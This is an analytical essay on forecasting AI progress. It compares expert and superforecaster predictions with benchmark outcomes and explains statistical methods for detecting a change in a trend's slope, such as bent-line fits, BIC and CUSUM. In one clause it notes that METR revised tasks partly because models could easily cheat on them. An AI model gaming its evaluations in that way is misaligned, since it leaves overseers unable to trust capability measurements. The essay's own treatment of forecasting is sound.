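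Many respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If people judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of such ranges should contain it. The actual share was 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. These figures suggest that people who follow AI closely can judge their uncertainty about benchmarks a year ahead reasonably well.

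Respondents did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of their ranges contained it. Extending the trend would not have fixed this. Many respondents did extend it, assuming revenue would grow two- or threefold a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even threefold growth from the correct starting figure gives only $19 billion.

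### Forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher estimate because recent progress might have been faster. She revisited the forecast a month later in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

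We can reproduce these figures by extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of just under five hours in November 2025. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, it reaches about 19 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubles every 131 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, it reaches about 41 hours. Cotra's median was therefore much closer to the slower trend than to the faster one.

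METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Cotra did not take the number literally. She gave more weight to the results on the 19 longest tasks, each over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She concluded that after ten more months of progress, agents were unlikely to fail half the time on 24-hour tasks, and she raised her guess for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours.

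METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons this long, but Claude Fable 5.2 scores 21 points higher than Opus 4.5 on the ECI, which converts to a horizon of about 90 to 125 hours. Even half that would be well above both Cotra's first median and the long-run line.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel was further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public many of the same questions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked all three groups to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. While the survey was still open, METR published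 a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

These medians are close to the slow trend line's projection. If the 80% horizon doubles every 207 days, as the 50% horizon did in the long run, it grows from 1.5 hours in April to 3.5 hours in December. With the 131-day doubling time, it reaches 5.8 hours. The panel's forecasts were therefore off partly because they matched the slower trend, whether or not its members were thinking about trend lines.

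The experts expected progress to slow a great deal after 2026. The institute reports that their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would take two and a half to three years. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Starting from the Mythos result, the fast line reaches eight hours in November 2026 and the slow one in February 2027.

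Benjamin Todd, a writer who took part in the panel, reviewed a wider range of forecasts in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had been the furthest behind. AI experts were closer but still too slow, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. If a reader had taken what the leaders predicted for six months ahead and expected it in six to 18 months, the forecasts would have been fairly good. Todd includes his own record:

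| Question | Typical panel forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |

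Todd's figure for work tasks is for a later year than the others in that row and could still prove right. Revenue was the only subject where he may have been too optimistic. He expected the leading companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, while superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. By his count, OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed $100 billion in July.

Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes in reading trend lines. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the earlier rate, so he often chose a number halfway between. He also read percentage scores too literally. Near the bottom of the S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

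Forecasts for FrontierMath depend heavily on where the trend line starts, even on the right scale. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. A straight logit line to that score from the 2% at the start of the survey gives about 89% for mid-September 2026, close to the actual 94%. A line that starts only a few weeks later, with o3's 24%, gives about 54%, which is 40 points too low. Yet a forecaster had good reason to prefer the second line, because it leaves out the one-time jump from o3.

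Experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the result depends on a handful of problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected 14% on the benchmark's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. But a reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those models had solved. Todd's 53% for the same date also suggests that scores on this benchmark depend on which problems are included.

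Mathematics research had no suitable trend line. Scores on FrontierMath had been rising quickly, but its problems had known answers, and nobody knew what score would mean that a model could solve an open problem. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. Murphy and colleagues found that their median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution its AI had found to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems like FrontierMath's and solving open ones.

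### A line and a panel on nearly the same question

The best direct comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI models estimate the probability of future events, such as a rise in inflation expectations or a person walking on Mars by 2030. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

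In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger published a trend line for the best models' forecasting scores in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Adjusted for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the leading model scored 0.101, where lower is better. The best models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year, and the fitted line reached the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani and colleagues contrasted this with public predictions by the statistician Nate Silver, who had said that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had said one or two.

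A few months later the institute asked its panel when AI would beat the superforecasters on this benchmark. The median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) by Good Judgment, the company that employs many of the superforecasters.

By July 2026, several AI systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* names systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The date projected by the trend line was therefore about four months too late, but the actual date was well inside the projection's interval. Cowen's forecast was also right, though he had not published a trend line.

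The panel was asked when AI would beat the human score, which is harder than matching it, as the systems had done by July. A lot of noise also makes it fairly easy for a system to be "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.14 for Google DeepMind's system, so if the system were really as good as the superforecasters, it would still finish at least this far behind them about one time in seven. That result is compatible with parity but also with a real human lead.

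Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts for the difference statistically, and it agrees that this adjustment gets less reliable over time. Some superforecasters on the panel had warned in advance that if enough systems take the test every two weeks, one will eventually pass by luck. The test conditions also differ from those behind the trend line, since most of the early models worked from simple prompts without access to news, while Cassi's system searches for information and combines the forecasts of several models.

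A tournament with current human opponents gives a similar result, however. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus competed against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points per question. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) had informally extended a line through forecasting scores and estimated that parity was about six months away, so parity in this tournament came a little earlier than forecast.

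The trend line did better than the panel on this question. The comparison is unusually fair because Bastani and colleagues published the line, with an interval, before anyone knew the result, but it is a single case.

### How far the record supports the claim

There are few others like it. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check how reliable its methods are. In most of the comparisons above, somebody scored people's forecasts and then compared them with a trend line drawn later. Whoever draws the line later can choose its starting date and scale, and the FrontierMath example shows that this choice can move a forecast by 35 points.

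The comparisons also aren't independent, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rose faster than expected in the same period, so forecasts that missed because progress sped up are closer to a single shared mistake than to separate ones.

The results also depend on the period scored. Todd scored forecasts over 18 months of very fast progress, when almost any optimist would look good. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the ECI record rose by less than four points. Cautious forecasters would probably have done better in a similar review at the end of that period.

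Selection among trend lines is also a problem. Suppose analysts follow 20 trend lines, each with an even chance of forecasting well in any given year. After three years, two or three should have a perfect record by luck. People will keep sharing those charts and forget the others. A good record is therefore weaker evidence for a famous line than for one that someone chose in advance.

Someone who in 2023 chose the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models as the main measure of AI progress would have been wrong twice, first when it flattened and again when it began to improve quickly in February 2026. Few people cite this as a failure of trend lines, because OpenAI published the figures only after the improvement.

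Expert forecasts are also hard to compare with trend lines because many experts already use the lines. Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." Cotra began with METR's line and adjusted it upwards, and Todd averaged two lines. The success of such forecasts is therefore partly due to the lines, and their errors may be too.

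The record supports a narrower claim than Schrittwieser's. For a benchmark on which models already score well above the guessing rate, a forecast for the next year should start from the recent trend. The least accurate forecasters usually expected less progress than the trend implied, either because a test seemed hard, as on Cybench, or because they thought progress would soon slow, as the panel did. There is much less evidence that a trend line is more accurate than people who know the trend well and adjust it for news. The two were equally accurate on SWE-bench Verified, and in January 2026 Cotra adjusted in the right direction but by too little.

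New benchmarks are the hardest to forecast because they have few scores at first, and most of those are close to zero. A forecaster can use the ECI to estimate how capable future models will be, but also needs to know how difficult the new benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. That error would make forecasts underestimate the pace of progress, as most of the human forecasts did.

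## Monitoring the line and testing for a change of slope

For each new model, a forecaster can first calculate the score's residual and check whether the score falls inside the prediction band. The band widens with time, so residuals from different dates are easier to compare when each is divided by the standard error of its forecast (the half-width of the band divided by its multiplier, q). The result is the standardised residual, z. Claude Fable 5.2 beat the nine-model line by 7.8 points, and the standard error for that date was 1.8 points, so its z was 4.3.

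### Why one high score is weak evidence

Even if the trend holds, one score in ten will fall outside a 90% band, and half of those will be above it. Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records in the 21 months to June 2026, or seven to eight a year. At that rate, the chance that at least one score lands above the band in a given year is about one in three. Across three unrelated trend lines, the chance of at least one such score is about two in three.

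The score may also be wrong. In its January 2026 update, METR reported that the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 2.3 times the best estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older tasks. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at METR's recent rate. Measurement error alone could therefore make a time horizon look five months early.

Ordinary scatter would produce a z as high as Fable 5.2's only about one time in 500, so chance is a poor explanation for that score. But a one-time jump, a faulty test, or an old trend line that was too shallow all along could produce the same residual as a real speed-up.

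Repeated surprises are stronger evidence than a single one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how a forecaster changed their mind about AI software engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above the author's expectations, but this alone led to only a small update, since some releases are bound to be large jumps. The author updated more when Opus 4.6, and probably the next two versions of Codex, beat expectations again.

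Even so, several misses in a row are not independent evidence, because they are all measured from the same fitted line. The four ECI records from February to June 2026 were all on or above the nine-model line but inside the band, and raising the line's slope by just one point a year would remove more than half of their total distance from it. A run of small positive residuals is good evidence that the slope is now higher than the fitted one, but weaker evidence that the slope changed recently.

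### Outlier, level shift or change of slope

An outlier is a single score far from the line, after which scores return to it. After a level shift, scores stay a constant distance above the old line, while after a change of slope, the distance keeps growing.

Suppose the old slope is 14 points a year, the noise is 2 points, and a new model comes out every two months. In the table, the third model is 7 points above the line in all three cases. The slope in the last column doubles at the start.

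| Release | Outlier | Level shift | Change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +2.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | +4.7 |
| 3 | +7 | +7 | +7.0 |
| 4 | 0 | +7 | +9.3 |
| 5 | 0 | +7 | +11.7 |
| 6 | 0 | +7 | +14.0 |

One more release is usually enough to identify an outlier, because a residual near 0 is easy to tell from one near 7 or 9 when the noise is 2 points. Telling a level shift from a change of slope takes longer. At the fourth release, the residuals expected in the two cases differ by 2.3 points, about the size of the noise, and the forecaster doesn't know the size of the shift in advance. The forecaster therefore has to see whether the residuals are still growing.

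The formula for the uncertainty of a slope gives the waiting time. With releases 3 to 5, the standard error of the growth in the residuals is 8.5 points a year, so the extra slope of 14 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Adding release 6 raises this to 2.6, and adding release 7 raises it to 3.7. It therefore takes about three releases (six months) after the first high score to get reasonable evidence of a doubled slope, and four to be fairly sure. The residuals of the first two releases would help a little.

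The slope is hard to measure over a short period, even if companies release many models. Releasing one every month instead of every two months would reduce the standard error after six months only from 5.4 to 4.5 points a year.

A forecaster who tracks only record-setting models will have more trouble recognizing an outlier. If a model scores 7 points above the line, models on the old trend need six months to match it. They set no records in that time, so a chart of records omits the scores that would show that the high score was an outlier. The forecaster should therefore also track strong models that fall short of the record.

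A level shift and a change of slope can also happen together. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that reasoning models had brought both.

### How long a change stays hidden

Suppose the slope rises by Δ points a year at time zero. After t years, the new trend is Δ × t points above the old line. If the noise is σ points and the forecaster wants a gap of z standard deviations before reacting, the gap is large enough when Δ × t = z × σ. The delay is therefore:

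t ≈ zσ / Δ

With noise of 2 points and a slope that rises from 14 to 28 points a year, a two-sigma gap takes 2 × 2 / 14 = 0.29 years, or 3.4 months. Smaller changes take much longer to show:

| New slope, points a year | Slope ratio | Delay for a two-sigma gap |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | 1.25 | 13.7 months |
| 21 | 1.5 | 6.9 months |
| 28 | 2 | 3.4 months |
| 56 | 4 | 1.1 months |

The delay shrinks in proportion to the noise. The nine reasoning models scattered around their line by only 1.14 points, which would cut the delay from 3.4 months to about two.

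In practice the wait is usually longer than 3.4 months, because at that point the average new model is only at the two-sigma mark and half of new models would still fall below it. For a 90% chance that a model released on a given day clears the mark, the gap has to be 3.3 standard deviations, which takes 5.6 months. Somebody also has to release and test a model at about that time. The formula also treats the old line as known exactly, although its slope is uncertain.

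The formula also assumes an abrupt change. In a summary of its work with Google DeepMind, Epoch AI warns that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods. If the slope climbed evenly from 14 to 28 points per year over a year, the gap after t years would be 7t² points and would reach 4 points after about nine months, rather than the 3.4 months it would take after an abrupt change.

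### Fitting a line with a bend

The formal test for a change of slope fits two models to the same scores, a straight line and a line with one bend, and asks whether the bend is worth having. The equation for the bent line is:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the breakpoint. Before it, the last term is zero and the slope is b. After it, the slope is b + c, so the slope ratio is (b + c) / b. The two segments meet at τ.

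For any chosen breakpoint, ordinary least squares gives a, b and c. To estimate the breakpoint, a computer tries many dates and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, tried 5,000 dates on data from 17 frontier models. It excluded the first and last tenths of the period, because a breakpoint near either end can leave very few models on one side.

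The bent line always fits at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty. Many analysts use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(Σ residual² / n) + k × ln n

The BIC differs from the AIC only in its penalty for each parameter, which is ln n instead of 2. With 17 AI models in the data, ln n is 2.8. The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four, counting the breakpoint, so the bend has to lower the BIC's fit term by more than 5.7 to improve the score. In Epoch AI's test it did, and the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. If both lines seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the bend are approximately e raised to half that difference, or between five and six to one.

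BIC can be badly misleading when the only evidence for a bend is one late score. Suppose Fable 5.2 were the only model tested after June 2026. A straight line fitted to the 13 earlier reasoning records and Fable 5.2 has a sum of squared residuals of 39.9. A line with a bend anywhere between 9 June and 9 November can pass exactly through Fable 5.2's score, reducing the sum to 15.0. BIC then falls from 19.9 to 11.5, and the apparent odds in favour of a bend are almost 70 to 1.

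However, the data barely constrain the slope ratio. If the bend is on 9 June, the new slope is 29 points a year, twice the old one, but if it is on 1 October, the new slope is 71 points a year, five times the old one. Both lines fit the data equally well, as would a model with an outlier or a level shift instead of a bend. *Over eight months of progress in two* shows the same sensitivity in practice. It quotes slope ratios of 1.86 and 4.28 from Anthropic's internal index, depending on which of two successive models marks the breakpoint.

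The bent line also can't represent a sudden jump, because its segments have to meet. If scores jump and then continue at the old rate, the best-fitting bent line typically approximates the jump with a steeper second segment, and may place the breakpoint before the jump. A forecaster who suspects a jump should add a term for it or fit two separate lines, as Epoch AI did in April 2026.

### Why searching for the breakpoint exaggerates the evidence

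Even if progress has been perfectly steady, random scatter will make some stretch of the data look steeper than the stretch before it, and a search over all dates will find the largest such apparent change. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time for a date chosen in advance will therefore give false alarms more often when the date is chosen from thousands because it shows the largest change.

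Searching for the best breakpoint raises the false-alarm rate, though by less than 5,000 separate tests would, because moving the bend by a day hardly changes the fit. Even if the search amounted to only five independent tests, the rate would rise from 5% to 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). BIC, like AIC, penalizes the breakpoint as if it were one ordinary parameter. But if the line is really straight, the breakpoint has no correct value, so the usual justification for the penalty fails.

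The forecaster can estimate the false-alarm rate by simulating several thousand straight-line histories with the same release dates and amount of noise as the real data, then running the whole search for a bend on each. The estimate is the share of histories in which the search finds a bend at least as convincing as the one in the real data.

Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from its 17 models, and the fit with a bend had the better BIC in about 80% of them. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. Resampling can't measure how often steady progress would produce such a bend, though, because every sample came from data that already had one.

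Resampling better shows how uncertain the date of a breakpoint is. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* removed a random fifth of METR's record-setting models, refitted the bent line, and repeated this a few thousand times. The middle 90% of the estimated breakpoints ran from the start of 2023 to May 2024, so an explanation that depends on the exact month of a breakpoint needs other support.

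### How well the test works on simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested this method on artificial histories in which they knew whether progress had sped up. In a typical history, 600 models came out over ten years, and capability rose by 0.55 units a year until a set date and faster after it. Thirty benchmarks grew harder at the original pace throughout. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%, which carry little information.

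The test then used only the benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability. It fitted a bent line to the frontier and reported an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold. It detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up.

The delay formula gives a similar answer. The paper's example noise level is 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points. Doubling the slope adds 0.55 units a year, so a two-sigma gap takes 2 × 0.05 / 0.55 = 0.18 years, or 2.2 months, to appear.

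Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half to four times the baseline, an eightfold increase, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The simple formula predicts eight times as long, but it uses only one model at a time. In a test that pools all the models since the change, each model adds evidence in proportion to (gap/σ)². The gap and the number of models both grow with time, so the total evidence grows as t³/σ². The time needed to reach a fixed amount of evidence is then proportional to σ^(2/3), and 8^(2/3) is 4. The close match with 4.1 may be partly luck, but it suggests that pooling makes a test much less sensitive to noise.

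The share of models that sped up mattered less. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The test measures progress at the frontier, so a minority of models speeding up can be enough to trigger it.

The size of the acceleration hardly affected how soon the test detected it, which surprised the researchers. The test found a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one, although both versions of the delay formula predict a large difference. One possible reason is that the simulated benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. Models improving eight times as fast would soon have scored above 95% on most of them, leaving the test with few usable scores. The same could happen in a real acceleration if nobody builds harder benchmarks in time.

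The test also raised many false alarms. In histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm is worth. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, and the test detects 90% of real accelerations. Both numbers are assumptions. In 100 such situations, 20 contain a real acceleration and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 38% of the other 80, or about 30. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore:

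0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.38) = 0.18 / 0.484 ≈ 37%

The alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 20% to 37%, so it is still more likely to be false than true. That probability would be 62% with the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations (14%) and 29% with the highest (54%). Under the same assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative, lowering the probability from 20% to 4%. But a change takes months to show, so this applies only to accelerations that began some time ago.

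### Adding up small surprises

A forecaster who repeats the test after every release gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. Ho and colleagues call their own method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that arrive one observation at a time. Its classic tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

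S starts at zero. After each release, the forecaster adds the standardised residual z to S and subtracts a fixed allowance k. If the result is negative, S goes back to zero. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

While the trend holds, z averages zero, so S tends to drift down and stay near zero. Once new scores are consistently more than k above the line, S climbs. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that k is usually set to half the smallest shift worth detecting. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5.

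Here is an invented series with one model a month and k = 0.5. The noise is again 2 points, and the slope doubles from 14 to 28 just after month 4.

| Month | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

With h = 3, the alarm comes in month 8, four months after the change, although no single score has yet reached two standard deviations. With h = 4, it comes in month 9. With h = 0.5, it would have come in month 3, before the change.

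The choice of h therefore trades speed against false alarms. If the z values are independent and follow a normal distribution, a standard approximation gives these averages for k = 0.5:

| h | Releases until a false alarm | Releases to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |

Raising h by one point delays detection by about two more releases and makes false alarms roughly a third as frequent. At seven or eight records a year, a false alarm occurs about every five years with h = 2 and about every 16 years with h = 3. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025) cites a proof by Lorden that no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same limit on false alarms. The proof assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change.

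AI scores don't meet those conditions. An error in the fitted slope pushes every later residual in the same direction, and by a growing amount, so S would eventually rise even if the trend had never changed. The false-alarm rates in the table are therefore too optimistic for a line fitted to nine models. On the ECI records of 2026, measured against that line, S goes from 0 in February to 0.4 in March, 1.8 in April and 2.4 in June. With h = 2, Claude Fable 5 would have set off the alarm in June. With h = 3, GPT-6 Astra would have set it off later in the year, with a score of 169 that was at least 2.8 points above the line. The June alarm alone would have justified a closer look, but not announcing a speed-up.

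Applications to AI trend lines are hard to find. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a cumulative sum to detect the step at which a model's written reasoning turns from uncertain to confident, but it doesn't track progress over time. Krakauer (2026) comes closer in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He studied 39 models from 2019 to 2025 to see how far a single general factor explains their scores on different benchmarks. He added the models in order of release, recalculated the factor's share of the variation on four benchmarks each time, and applied a cumulative sum to the results.

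The sum reached its maximum in early 2024. A deviation that large was rare in 10,000 random reorderings of the sequence (p = 0.004). Krakauer reads this as a sign that general ability explained less of the variation after that point, as models began to specialise. He also points out two flaws in the test. Successive values share nearly all their data, and random reordering can't distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden change. The analysis was retrospective, and it examined how benchmarks move together, not how fast they rise. Still, a change in how benchmarks relate to each other could affect the trend line of a combined index.

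### A routine fixed in advance

All these tests leave room for choice, and someone who has already seen a striking score will be tempted to choose whatever makes it look more, or less, important. The range can be large. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Forecasters can protect themselves by writing down four decisions before the next model arrives. For the ECI, they might look like this:

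| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Data rule | Use all main releases from the leading companies, and mark the records. Take every score from one release of the index. |
| Window | Fit the line to records from September 2024 to a fixed date, and keep that line for a year. |
| Threshold | Raise an alarm when the cumulative sum, with k = 0.5, exceeds 3. |
| Response | Check the measurement and a second index first. Publish forecasts for both slopes, and decide between them after three more releases. |

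The fitting window matters because refitting the line after every release moves it toward the new scores, which makes a change of slope harder to detect. For example, adding the four records from early 2026 to the nine-model fit reduced Fable 5.2's residual by 1.7 points. When Epoch AI revises old scores, the forecaster should refit the line to the same models.

After an alarm, publishing both trend lines with their probabilities keeps the disagreement visible until the next few releases show which line fits better. The alternative is to combine them into one forecast. If the chance of a doubled slope is 37%, the probability-weighted average of 14 and 28 points a year is about 19. That is a sensible number for someone who has to give only one, but it matches neither theory, and Todd blamed some of his worst forecasts on choosing a number halfway between two trends.

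A threshold also has to be precise enough that two people with the same data would agree on whether progress has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. The words "expect", "sustained" and "plausible" all leave room for this disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly found it plausible that the company's models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

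The AI Futures Project, for example, regularly updates its forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two of its forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. The earlier estimate implied 4.5-fold growth per year, while Kokotajlo's new one implies 8-fold and Lifland's 6.3-fold.

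They gave three reasons: METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend than the old ones, new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, and the group had analysed the existing data further. Only the new models were fresh evidence about progress, and the group added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so this evidence did not depend on one lucky release. The revised tasks changed the measurement, and METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes.

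The revision also depended on judgment as well as the trend line. The group forecasts when AI will become an "Automated Coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought this would require, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, without any change in the slope. The group listed the two changes separately, so readers can accept one and reject the other.

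By August 2026 the group had again hardly changed its forecasts, but it had changed its method. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives less weight to the time horizon, partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, that speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The extra output, as a multiple of normal output, therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

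The forecasters corrected that rate for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend, by replacing the model's release date with the later date on which the old line would have reached its score. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The correction keeps one exceptional model from setting the slope of the forecast, but it would make the forecast too slow if Mythos was the start of a lasting change of slope.

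## Measurement faults that look like a change of trend

A measurement error that is the same for every model doesn't change the slope of a trend line. For example, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts at METR's tasks into account would lengthen the models' time horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly change the doubling time. The line bends only if the error differs between earlier and later models:

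measured slope = true slope + yearly change in the error

### Changed tasks

METR revised its task suite in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

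| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

With the new task suite, the estimated horizons of the oldest models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. The latter change raises estimated growth from 10-fold a year to 17-fold. The new suite covered fewer models, but the doubling time also falls when the same two models are compared on both suites. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled every 188 days on the old tasks and every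 148 days on the new ones.

Mixing scores from the two versions of the suite can be worse than using either version alone. Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 137 days on the old suite and 158 days on the new one. Combining o3's old score with Opus 4.5's new score gives 126 days.

Testing the same models on both versions of the task suite can catch this. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) fits a line that predicts the logarithm of the new horizon from the logarithm of the old one for seven models. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The slope was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.21 gives 137 days, so the change of tasks accounts for most of the drop to 131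 days.

Seven models are too few to measure the stretch precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a stretch of 10% would take about 31 models with scores on both versions. The result can also depend on the scale. For six models with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope is 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in percentage points.

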